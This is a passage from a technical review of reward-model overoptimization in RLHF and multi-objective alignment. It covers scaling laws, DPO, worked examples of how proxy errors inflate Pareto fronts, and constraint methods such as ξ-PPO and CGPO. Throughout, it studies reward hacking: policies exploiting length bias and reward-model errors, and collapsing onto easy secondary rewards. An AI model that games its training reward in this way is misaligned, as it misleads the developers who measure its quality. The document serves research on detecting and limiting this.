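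The fourth kind in the taxonomy is adversarial, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao's team thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their scaling laws may fail for models strong enough to do it.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) traces overoptimization to similar sources. Policies drift away from the comparison data, and labelers fall back on simple cues such as length, bullet points and politeness. The paper applies to reward models the parameter averaging used in Rewarded Soups, which Ramé also led. The team fitted several reward models to the same comparisons of summaries, with different settings and data orders, and averaged their parameters. During reinforcement learning, a separate control reward rose and then collapsed, but the collapse came later when the proxy was an average of more models, up to the ten they tried.

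A policy trained on such an average won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on a single reward model. The judge was the same kind of language model that had labeled the training data, so, as in the synthetic MODPO experiment, it cannot expose biases that the policy learned from those labels. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the reward models, but it also cannot remove a bias found throughout the labels, such as a preference for length.

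### When the reward is implicit

Policies trained with DPO still overoptimize, even though DPO uses no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* for DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven penalty strengths. In place of a gold reward, they used the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

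The win rates rose and then fell, as Gao's gold rewards did. With weak penalties, policies often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as their KL divergence grew. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well as Gao's formula and has the same shape as Gao's best-of-n curve. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls, but they do not determine the exact form of the curve.

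The explanation for DPO is somewhat different from the one for a separate reward model. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward, where β here is the penalty strength, and the loss constrains this reward only through differences between the responses in each pair. Rafailov et al. give an example with three possible responses and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. The loss is lowest when the first two responses have equal reward. A policy can achieve this by splitting its probability evenly between them or by giving nearly all of it to the third response, which appears in neither comparison. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so many policies fit them equally well, including some that favor responses unlike any in the data.

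The team also found that smaller models, and models held to a smaller KL divergence, relied more on response length. Correcting for length changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, so length cannot be the only feature these policies exploit.

Zhong's team scored the DPO versions of *Panacea* by the accuracy of their implicit rewards on labeled pairs. Rafailov's team compared this kind of accuracy with win rates and found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak correlation for IPO, but only because larger models were better at both. A slightly larger hypervolume on this measure, such as *Panacea*'s lead of about 1% over Rewarded Soups, is thus poor evidence that the models on one front give better responses than those on the other.

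### A repeat with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated Gao's synthetic setup with recent models and focused on the effect of the amount of data, which Gao's team could not reduce to a clean formula. Their gold model is a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, more than ten times the size of Gao's, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy, with n up to 8,192.

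The peak gold reward grew very slowly, in line with √(log M), which rose only from 2.5 to 3.6 as the amount of data, M, increased 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. The nearest alternative, log M, explained 99.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the square-root fit at that proxy size. The larger proxies give better evidence for the square root.

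The team derive the formula from a simple model in which gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data are uninformative about any other response. Even a perfect use of the data can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response among those compared. The expected maximum of N normal draws grows no faster than σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward. A separate argument limits the gain from a KL divergence of K nats to σ√(2K). Together these give

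gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If 2pM = 1,000, the logarithm is 6.9. The bound then stops rising at 6.9 nats, and any movement beyond that adds risk without raising the ceiling. The practical advice is to let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The theory does not explain why gold reward falls. The construction showing that the bound is nearly attainable uses a proxy equal to the expected gold reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the gold reward on average. The decline in Gao's curves requires a proxy with systematic errors, such as scoring longer responses too highly.

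Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they randomized the labels so that about a third disagreed with the gold model. The results also held when, instead of using best-of-n, they reweighted sampled responses by their exponentiated proxy scores, which approximates the exact solution of the penalized objective. They did not train a policy by reinforcement learning or collect human ratings, and they name both as next steps.

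## How errors in each reward model change the shape of the front

A Pareto front involves several reward models with different errors, and how strongly training optimizes each one depends on the preference weights. The gap between proxy and gold reward therefore varies along the front, which changes the front's shape as well as its size.

An example with made-up numbers makes these changes easy to calculate, but it leaves out a good deal.

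### Two rewards with independent errors

Take two objectives, helpfulness (objective 1) and harmlessness (objective 2). As before, each proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error:

r_i = g_i + e_i

The two errors are independent of each other and of both gold rewards. Across the starting model's responses to a prompt, all four are normally distributed with mean zero.

Linear scalarization trains on the weighted sum w·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. As with a single reward, the exact solution of the penalized objective reweights each response by exp(λ w·r) / Z, with λ = 1/β. For normal distributions this reweighting moves the averages and leaves the spreads alone. The average of any score z moves by

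λ · Cov(z, w·r)

and the policy ends up at a KL divergence of

λ² · Var(w·r) / 2

The second formula comes from averaging the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, which is λ w·r − log Z, under the new policy. There w·r averages λ Var(w·r), so the first term averages λ² Var(w·r). For a normal variable, log Z equals λ² Var(w·r) / 2, and subtracting it leaves λ² Var(w·r) / 2.

Now apply the first formula to r_i and then to g_i. The two covariances differ only by w_i Var(e_i), so

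apparent gain − gold gain = λ · w_i · Var(e_i)

At a given λ, an objective's score is too high by an amount proportional to the objective's weight and to the variance of its reward model's error. An objective with zero weight therefore has an accurate score.

### Three policies at 2 nats

In this example, the gold rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness each have a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of −0.5, so they conflict. The error variance is 0.25 for the helpfulness model and 1 for the harmlessness model. Three policies with different reward weights w all stop at a KL divergence of 2 nats, so λ = 2/√Var(w·r).

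At equal weights, for example, Var(w·r) is 0.5625 and λ is 2.67. The covariance of w·r with the harmlessness proxy is 0.75, so the apparent gain is 2.0. Its covariance with gold harmlessness is 0.25, so the gold gain is 0.67. The table gives each score as (helpfulness, harmlessness), along with the scores that error-free reward models would produce at the same KL divergence.

| Weights | Apparent scores | Gold scores | Gold scores with perfect reward models |
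|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2.24, −0.89) | (1.79, −0.89) | (2, −1) |
| (½, ½) | (1.00, 2.00) | (0.67, 0.67) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.71, 2.83) | (−0.71, 1.41) | (−1, 2) |
| Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The apparent hypervolume is about twice the gold hypervolume. The apparent gain is 25% too large at the helpfulness end and 100% too large at the harmlessness end, so the front is stretched along the harmlessness axis, which has the noisier reward model.

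Because λ changes with the weights when the KL divergence is fixed, the excess stops rising before the end of the front. For harmlessness, it rises from 1.33 at a weight of one half to a peak of 1.49 near a weight of 0.71, then falls to 1.41 at a weight of one.

### Equal weights that look unequal

The equally weighted policy improves both gold rewards by 0.67, but on the plot it appears to gain twice as much harmlessness as helpfulness. A developer who wants a balanced policy would probably move weight to helpfulness. The apparent scores are equal, at 1.46 each, when the helpfulness weight is about 0.59. The gold scores of that policy are 1.05 for helpfulness and 0.32 for harmlessness, so the correction has halved the real gain in harmlessness.

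Rescaling the rewards does not help. Suppose the developer divides each reward by its standard deviation, as Rewards-in-Context does, and then applies equal weights. The plot shows both rewards up by 1.17 standard deviations, but the gold gains are 0.93 and 0.44. Noise increases a reward's standard deviation, so rescaling shrinks the noisier reward more and reduces its influence on training.

### A front beyond what perfect reward models could reach

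With perfect reward models, the equally weighted policy would reach (1, 1) at a KL divergence of 2 nats. The apparent score is (1, 2), but a policy would need about 4.7 nats to really attain that, even with perfect reward models.

Finance has long had a version of this problem. Investors estimate the returns and risks of assets from past data and compute an efficient frontier, the portfolios with the highest expected return at each level of risk. *Threshold-Based Portfolio* (2017) distinguishes three curves: the true frontier, which would require knowing the real parameters; the estimated frontier, computed from the data; and the actual frontier, which shows how the portfolios on the estimated frontier really perform. These correspond, in order, to the columns for perfect reward models, apparent scores and gold scores.

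The curves for investment portfolios fall in the same order. In *Second Order Risk* (2009), the forecast frontier looks better than the true frontier, while the portfolios' realized risk is well above what perfect information would allow. The naive forecasts were too optimistic by a factor of two on average. *Consistent Estimation of the High-Dimensional Efficient Frontier* (2024) also finds that the usual sample estimate is too optimistic and exaggerates the slope of the frontier. The cause is the same as with reward models, since optimization favors assets whose returns the data happen to overstate.

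### Noise does the most harm where objectives conflict

Each gold point in the table is the perfect-reward point for the same weights, scaled toward the origin by a factor of 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.67 for equal weights and 0.71 for harmlessness alone. In this model, then, independent errors waste part of the KL divergence but don't change the direction in which the gold scores improve. With perfect reward models, the equally weighted policy could have reached the same gold scores with a KL divergence of 0.89 nats instead of 2.

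The waste is greatest at equal weights because the two gold rewards partly cancel when added, and the errors do not. The gold rewards contribute 0.25 to the variance of the weighted sum there and the errors contribute 0.31, so errors account for 56% of the variation that training selects on. The share is 20% for helpfulness alone and 50% for harmlessness alone. At equal weights, the share would be 29% if the gold rewards had a correlation of +0.5, and it would approach 100% as the correlation approached −1.

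This is a problem for multi-objective training. People build fronts because their objectives conflict, and many want a policy from the middle of the front.

### When gains peak and fall

In the calculation so far, optimizing the policy further for an objective always raises that objective's gold reward, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues, gold rewards peak and then fall. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, found the same rise and fall in a held-out evaluation score as each of two rewards increased. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this pattern occurs with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards.

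A crude change to the example adds a peak. Suppose that each reward model has a proxy point at an apparent score of 2, and that each point of apparent score beyond it takes 1.5 points off the gold score that the straight-line calculation gives. The apparent scores stay as they were. At 2 nats the gold scores become

- (1.43, −0.89) for helpfulness alone
- (0.67, 0.67) for equal weights
- (−0.71, 0.17) for harmlessness alone

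Every policy with a harmlessness weight above one half, including the one trained only for harmlessness, is now both less harmless and less helpful than the equally weighted policy, so it is dominated. The upper half of the real front bends inward, but the plot still shows those policies as the most harmless ones available. The gold hypervolume drops only from 3.1 to 2.9, because the remaining policies cover most of the same area.

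With further training, the policy at the other end of the front also becomes dominated. At 8 nats every apparent gain doubles, giving apparent scores of (4.47, −1.79), (2, 4) and (−1.41, 5.66). The gold scores are (−0.13, −1.79), (1.33, −1.67) and (−1.41, −2.66), so the middle policy dominates both others. All three policies are now less harmless than the starting model. With (−1, −1) as the reference point, the apparent hypervolume has risen from 6.4 to 15, while the gold hypervolume has dropped to zero.

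### Methods compared at different KL divergences

Differences in KL divergence can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose method A, with equal weights, reaches the apparent scores (1.0, 2.0) at 2 nats, as in the table. Method B gains 10% less at any given KL divergence, so at 2 nats it would reach (0.9, 1.8). If B's published run continued to 4.5 nats, its gains would be 1.5 times as large, or (1.35, 2.7). B would then dominate A on the plot, although A scores higher at any given KL divergence.

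If the rewards have the peaks described above, B's responses are also worse overall. B's gold scores are 0.90 for helpfulness and −0.15 for harmlessness, an average of 0.38, compared with 0.67 for A. Although B was ahead on both axes of the plot, it is behind on the equally weighted total that both methods were trying to maximize.

Training runs can easily end up with unequal KL divergence by accident. In the Rewarded Soups experiments, Rame and colleagues kept the default hyperparameters and changed only the reward between runs. This is a natural way to make runs comparable, but it doesn't ensure that they diverge equally from the initial model.

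In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the distance can vary. They trained Qwen3 models of two sizes on one reward at a time for 300 steps. One reward was for correct answers, and the others were simple secondary rewards, such as a point for answering in fewer than 200 tokens. On both mathematics and programming tasks, a policy trained on a secondary reward moved 2.8 to 23 times as far in KL divergence per generated token as the one trained for correctness.

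The ratios would be smaller if calculated per response where the secondary reward led to very short answers, some of which ended after about nine tokens. The secondary rewards were also artificial and easy to satisfy. Learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness may produce smaller differences, but the experiment shows that equal numbers of training steps do not guarantee equal KL divergence.

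Matching the KL divergence of two runs removes this problem if they use the same method, but only partly if they use different methods. Gao and colleagues point out that changes to a policy can increase its KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter the policy's behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence. The same study found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked more alike when compared at equal proxy reward than at equal KL divergence, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold peak.

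### Errors that the reward models share

So far the two errors have been independent, but reward models fitted to the same labelers' comparisons probably share some errors, such as a preference for long answers. If both errors come entirely from response length and their variances stay at 0.25 and 1, then e₁ = 0.5s and e₂ = s, where s is the response's length in standard deviations above the average.

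The two errors have a covariance of 0.5, which cancels the covariance of −0.5 between the gold rewards. The proxy rewards are therefore uncorrelated, and anyone who looked only at them would conclude that helpfulness and harmlessness do not conflict.

| Weights | Apparent scores | Gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2.24, 0) | (1.79, −0.89) |
| (½, ½) | (1.39, 2.22) | (0.55, 0.55) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2.83) | (−0.71, 1.41) |
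| Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | 9.1 | 2.8 |

Training for helpfulness alone appears to leave harmlessness unchanged, but it actually lowers it by 0.89. The apparent hypervolume is higher than with independent errors of the same size (9.1 versus 6.4), and the gold hypervolume is lower (2.8 versus 3.1). The equally weighted policy is harmed most, because both rewards push it toward longer answers. Its average response is 1.7 standard deviations longer than the starting model's.

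Errors in opposite directions have the reverse effect. If the helpfulness model favors length and the harmlessness model penalizes it by the same amounts as before, the proxies conflict more than the gold rewards do. Equal weights then cancel part of the error, and the gold gains rise to 0.89 on each objective. The apparent gains are 0.45 for helpfulness and 1.79 for harmlessness, so the plot understates the improvement in helpfulness and overstates the improvement in harmlessness. Moskovitz's team found that the correlation between real reward models shifts the point at which optimization should stop.

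Some evidence of conflict between objectives may be lost before anyone fits a reward model. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that researchers commonly discard comparisons in which the labeler cannot choose between the two options. They argue that these comparisons are informative because one option may be better on one objective and worse on another.

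Their alternative lets the labeler mark a pair as incomparable, then fits a reward with several dimensions to all the labeler's answers. This is harder than fitting an ordinary reward model because, as they prove, no model of the labeler that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss when there are two or more objectives. Their bound on the learning error therefore includes a term that does not vanish. They also derive guarantees about the Pareto front that the learned rewards produce, but these results do not describe how far a policy trained on those rewards would overoptimize.

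### Where the normal distribution fails

The example assumes that extreme errors are as rare as in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when they are more common. It also models the proxy as true utility plus an error, and distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose extremes are very rare, from heavy-tailed errors, whose extremes are still rare but much more common.

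If the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility is also light-tailed and has no upper bound, they prove that relaxing the KL penalty can raise true utility without limit. This agrees with the straight-line calculation above. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL divergence, with almost no gain in utility.

Suppose a reward model overrates one response in 100,000 by 1,000 points. A policy that makes such responses 100 times as common still produces them only once in 1,000 responses. Its average proxy reward rises by about 1 point, with a KL divergence of about 0.004 nats. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require 0.5 nats. On a front, the policy would seem to have improved greatly on one axis with almost no loss on the others, and reporting the KL divergence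 would make it look especially efficient.

Kwa's team also tested real reward models. The 7-billion-parameter Starling model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by 0.026 points and added about 13 nats of KL divergence.

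These checks support the normal distribution as a rough description, but they cover only two older reward models and measure total scores, not errors. The researchers add that error and utility do not seem to be independent in practice. In the broader theory summarized by *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful while the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail becomes heavier.

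Reward errors that depend on a response's true quality can do harm even when they aren't extreme. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature. If the spurious feature varies with acceptability, training reweights responses by an additional factor. The paper gives an example with two possible responses in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

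It also matters which responses the reward model gets wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect exactly for a hypothetical model that has five possible outputs and starts with an average true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates rare, poor outputs, optimization first raises the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowers it to about 0.40. When the proxy overrates an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the beginning. A strict KL penalty offers little protection against this second error, because the policy can exploit it without moving far from its starting point.

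### Preference weights that lose their effect

In the normal model, a small change in the weights produces a small change in the policy, so a grid of weights gives an evenly spread front. This does not always happen in experiments with several rewards.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator on four rewards. With equal weights, the trained model's images scored higher than the starting model's on HPS in 83% of cases, but on the other three rewards in only 47% to 52%. Reducing the weight of HPS to a tenth of the total lowered the 83% only to 80%.

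HPS is one of the less accurate reward models in that study. It predicted human preferences correctly in 73% of comparisons, compared with about 88% for the two best models. The large gain on HPS is therefore what the normal model predicts for a noisy reward. However, CLIP, the least accurate reward at 60%, hardly gained at all, which does not fit the normal model. Differences in scale and difficulty between the rewards could also explain the pattern.

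In the experiments by Li, Woo and colleagues, the weights sometimes had no lasting effect. In one test, the main reward was for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and the secondary reward was for a negative final answer, whether or not it was correct. The correct answer was negative for about 5% of the problems. The team tried five weights on the secondary reward, from 0.1 to 0.5. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, every weight eventually led to nearly 100% negative answers, and only 2% to 3% of answers were correct, compared with 31% after training for correctness alone. Smaller weights only delayed the collapse, so a front plotted from these runs would show all five settings at practically the same point.

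The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is part of the explanation. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If none of eight responses to a hard problem is correct, four of them are negative and the secondary weight is 0.1, then four responses receive a reward of 0.1 and the others receive 0. After rescaling, these rewards are +1 and −1, the same as they would be with a weight of 0.9. The preference weight therefore has no effect on prompts that the model cannot yet solve.

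The team also prove a more general result for a simplified version of GRPO with two yes-or-no rewards. One action always earns the easy reward, and another earns the harder, primary reward most of the time. If the training signal treats the rewards symmetrically, the policy converges to the easy action from any starting point. In their example, the easy action earns only slightly more on average (1.10 points versus 1.01), but training still pushes its probability toward 100%. For a user who values the primary reward nine times as much as the other, this lowers the true reward from 0.83 to 0.19.

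Neither reward in that proof contains an error. The loss arises only because training weights the rewards equally and the user does not. This problem is therefore separate from the exploitation of errors in the normal model, although both can occur in the same training run. The experiments used a mechanical check of correctness and artificial secondary rewards, so they do not show how often a front built from learned reward models collapses in this way.

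The outcome also depended on the size of the model and on the secondary reward. At 4 billion parameters, a policy trained with a weight of 0.1 on a reward for negative answers solved 62% of held-out problems in at least one of four attempts, nearly the 63% reached by training for correctness alone. With the same weight on a reward for brevity, the policy produced nine-token guesses and solved 21%.

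## Correlated reward models and limits on each reward

Preference weights set how much each reward counts, but not how far each should rise. With one reward, a developer can measure the gold reward periodically and stop the run when it starts to fall. With several rewards, the run passes each proxy point at a different time, so no single stopping time suits them all. In the two-reward example with peaks, the equally weighted policy reached the proxy point for harmlessness when it was only halfway to the one for helpfulness.

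Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a separate limit for each reward. They tested the idea in what they believe is the first study of overoptimization with a composite reward.

### Two rewards and a held-out score

The team fine-tuned GPT-2 to write the next line of conversations from DailyDialog, a dataset of dialogues between people. Both rewards compare the model's line with the original. METEOR, a metric from machine translation, measures how well the two lines match in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier gives both lines the same intent, such as "inform" or "question", and 0 otherwise. The paper calls both of them reward models, although neither was fitted to human comparisons.

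The team used an average of six other text metrics instead of human ratings. BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2 measure overlap with the person's line, and the other three describe the variety and length of the output. The team rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 over the values seen in their single-reward runs, averaged each group of three, and then averaged the two results.

They chose these metrics so that Goodhart's law would hold for both rewards, and state that they were not trying to model human preferences. The held-out score therefore falls by design, and its fall does not show how often overoptimization happens in dialogue. The experiment is best read as a test bed with a known peak. The overlap metrics have much in common with METEOR, because all four compare the same two lines.

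To locate the peaks, the team trained on one reward at a time with PPO and no KL penalty, using five random seeds for each reward. The held-out score rose and then fell as each reward increased, and also as the KL divergence increased.

### The joint proxy point

The team then fitted a surface to the held-out scores from all these runs as a function of their intent and METEOR scores. The surface was highest at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, which differs from the pair of proxy points found by looking at each reward separately.

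A made-up formula shows why the two can differ. Let a and b be the gains on two rewards, and let the held-out score be

2a + 2b − a² − b² − ab

The score peaks at a = 1 when b is zero, and at b = 1 when a is zero. But a policy at (1, 1) scores 1, while a policy at (⅔, ⅔) scores 1.33. The term −ab represents a flaw that both rewards encourage, such as padding, so as one reward rises, the score peaks at a lower value of the other. If the term were +ab, the joint peak would move outward to (2, 2).

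The fitted surface is weak evidence for the exact location of the peak. Each run pursued only one reward, so the measurements follow a few paths across the plane, yet the team fitted a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, which has 66 coefficients. They hid the regions with little data, a step they call purely heuristic. They also point out that the peak is a feature of the fitted surface and that no run reached it. A better test would be to train toward that point and check whether the held-out score is higher.

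### From proxy points to constraints

Ordinary training maximizes the rewards and penalizes distance from the starting model. The method that did best, ξ-PPO, reverses these roles. It keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model, on the condition that each reward reaches its proxy point:

minimize KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to average intent = 0.48 and average METEOR = 0.23

Each condition has a Lagrange multiplier, which is a weight that training adjusts as it goes. One round of training works as follows:

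1. The policy writes responses, and the algorithm compares the average of each reward with its threshold.
2. A reward's multiplier rises if the average is below the threshold and falls if it is above.
3. The policy takes a PPO step on the sum of the two rewards and the negative KL term, with the current multipliers as weights on the rewards.

To keep the weights stable, the method squashes each multiplier into the range from −1 to 1 and gives the KL term a weight of 2 minus their sum. Unlike fixed preference weights, these change during training. Early on, when both rewards are too low, the two reward weights might each be 0.9, leaving 0.2 for the KL term, which keeps the model close to its starting point. If intent later overshoots, its weight might fall to −0.3 while METEOR's is 0.1, which gives the KL term a weight of 2.2. Training then pushes intent back down.

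The team compared five methods:

| Method | What training pursues | Condition on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards, with a target for KL divergence | None |
| PPO-SAT | Smallest weighted squared distance from the proxy points | None |
| µ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | At least its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards | At most its proxy point |
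| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Equal to its proxy point |

### What the comparisons found

All methods trained for 128,000 steps with five seeds. PPO and PPO-SAT used the best reward weights from ten tuning runs, the same number used to find the proxy points. µ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest held-out scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. µ-PPO's intent score drifted above its proxy point, which may explain the difference. All-PPO scored lower, probably because it maximizes the same rewards that its constraints limit. Its rewards and multipliers oscillated during training.

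Raising or lowering both thresholds by 10% gave worse results. With lower thresholds, the held-out score rose faster at first but leveled off sooner. With higher ones, the policy neglected the KL term and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. The raised intent threshold was about 0.53, above the range the team plotted for the single-reward runs, so the policy may have been unable to reach it. In a separate comparison, the joint proxy points gave better results than the two found separately, which supports the surface despite its limited data.

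When Moskovitz and colleagues trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds, ξ-PPO was more stable. However, the published version of their paper reports that one ξ-PPO run became unstable after about twice the usual training time. Its METEOR score fell below the threshold, and its held-out score also fell. Their theory guarantees only that the average of the policies over training converges, so the final policy may not.

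Finding the proxy points took ten runs. To save computation, the team also searched for thresholds within a single run. They started with three pairs of thresholds, trained the policy toward each, measured its held-out score and replaced the worst pair with a new guess. This search used 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for the ten preliminary runs and a final run, and still scored well. The team caution that only a small region of threshold pairs was feasible, so the starting guesses may already have included a good one.

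The published version repeats this search with three rewards and three seeds. The search again beat tuned PPO, using one-third as many training steps. The third reward was BLEU, which is also one of the six metrics in the team's held-out score, so this test was not fully held out.

These results come from one dataset and a small model released in 2019. The printed samples show that the scores measure little about the quality of conversation. In one, a speaker says that NYU rejected them. The person in the dataset replied, "I am really sorry to hear that", and the ξ-PPO policy replied, "What did you do?"

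The method also needs some access to the gold reward to locate each proxy point. The paper suggests pausing training occasionally to collect human or AI feedback. If a developer can do this, the comparison with tuned PPO is fair, since tuning the weights also requires gold reward measurements.

### Removing a known error from the reward

A developer who knows what a reward model gets wrong can try to remove the error before training the policy. *ODIN* (2024), from researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, does this for response length. Its reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and their sum is trained to predict which response people preferred. Additional loss terms train the length output to correlate with token count and the quality output not to. The policy then trains on the quality output alone.

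The researchers fitted the model to 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for this one, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

Some of the error remained. When people preferred the shorter response, the ordinary reward model picked the right one 39.3% of the time. *ODIN* raised this to 45.4%, still worse than chance. When people preferred the longer response, *ODIN* lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 82.4%.

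The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with many settings and plotted each policy's win score, as judged by GPT-4, against its average response length. They then compared the upper edges of the plots. *ODIN* was ahead at every length from 210 tokens up, and the starting model averaged 220. The upper edge of a noisy plot tends to rise with the number of points, which favors the baselines here because they had a larger search over settings.

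Subtracting a fixed penalty per token from the ordinary reward also raised the front, but by less. A stronger KL penalty kept responses short but lowered the win score. In a small study, eight college students also preferred the new policies to baselines of similar length.

If a preference for length were the only error two reward models shared, this technique would remove the false agreement between them in the example with shared errors. The technique requires someone to identify the error and measure it in each response. The researchers leave other kinds of errors to future work.

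### Judges that veto responses

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, combines reward models with pass-or-fail checks called judges. Its method, constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), sorts prompts into five tasks: general chat, instruction following, math and coding, user engagement, and harmful requests. The limit on KL divergence and the set of judges vary by task. One reward model scores helpfulness in chat, instruction following, and math and coding, and two others score engagement and safety. Some judges are programs that run unit tests on code or compare a math answer with the known one. Others are language models that look for false claims, unsafe content or needless refusals.

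In the version based on policy gradients, called CRPG, the reward for a response y comes from three factors:

reward = pass(y) · σ(r(y) − r(y₀)) · max(1 − log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] / KL_max, 0)

The first factor is 0 if any judge rejects the response and 1 otherwise. The second compares the response with a baseline answer y₀ to the same prompt and lies between 0 and 1, so an extreme reward score cannot dominate. The third shrinks as the response becomes more likely under the policy relative to the reference model. For example, a response that scores one point above the baseline and has a log ratio of half the limit gets a reward of 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.37 if no judge rejects it, and 0 otherwise.

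ξ-PPO limits the average of a proxy reward. CGPO leaves the average free and blocks particular responses that the reward model is likely to overrate. It has no multipliers to tune, but the developers must know each reward model's weaknesses in advance.

Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for 600 steps and compared CGPO with PPO, which used a single reward model trained on all the preference data. The difference was clearest on programming problems without worked examples in the prompt. On the MBPP benchmark, the starting policy solved 51% of these problems, PPO solved 0.2% and CGPO's CRPG variant solved 63%. With four worked examples, PPO and CRPG both solved 62%. The PPO policy could evidently still write correct code, so its score without examples probably collapsed because the way it answered had changed.

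The team ran CRPG again without any judges. Its scores on these problems also began to fall after about 180 steps, so the separate reward models and KL limits were not enough to prevent the collapse.

On safety, the three versions of CGPO ended at different trade-offs, as these percentages show (lower is better on both measures):

| Policy | Safety violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2% | 17% |
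| PPO | 3% | 12% |
| CGPO, CRPG | 5% | 4% |
| CGPO, CRRAFT | 2% | 12% |
| CGPO, CODPO | 1% | 24% |

No policy in the table dominates any of the three CGPO versions, and CRRAFT dominates both baselines. The classifier that counted violations resembles LlamaGuard2, the safety judge used in training, so the two may share errors. Xu and colleagues write that CGPO improves the Pareto front, but the three points come from three optimizers, not from different preference weights. PPO uses a single merged reward model, so the experiment never tests a weighted sum of separate rewards, the approach that the paper criticizes.

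### Later work on constraints

*PIRA* (2025), which proposes a more robust reward model, argues that constraint methods often leave some of a model's learning potential unused. The test with lower thresholds supports this, since ξ-PPO then leveled off at a lower score. With well-placed thresholds, however, ξ-PPO beat unconstrained training, so how much the limits hold a policy back depends on how accurately the developer can locate the proxy points.

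Several 2026 papers work on the optimization itself. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the lack of a theoretical guarantee for the final policy, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledged. It divides the objectives into those that training maximizes and those that must reach a minimum score. A minimum prevents training from neglecting a reward, but the maximized rewards have no ceiling and can still pass their proxy points. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states constraints as thresholds on yes-or-no indicators, which suits rules that a program can check.

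*CONCUR* (October 2026) gives some rewards priority over others instead of using multipliers or thresholds of this kind. It applies the priority to every pair of responses in a group. In its mixture of tasks, the learned reward model for writing is an auxiliary reward, subordinate to a primary one. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to avoid plain sums. Adding rewards that differ in scale, variance or difficulty can discard information that the policy needs to learn.

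An average reward can also hide problems on individual prompts. Ba and colleagues, who study image generators, count an image as reward-hacked if at least one reward exceeds its feasible upper bound and people would judge the image to be below the minimum quality. By this definition, a policy could exactly meet a threshold on average reward and still produce hacked outputs, as long as low scores on other outputs offset the high ones.

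### Limits along a whole front

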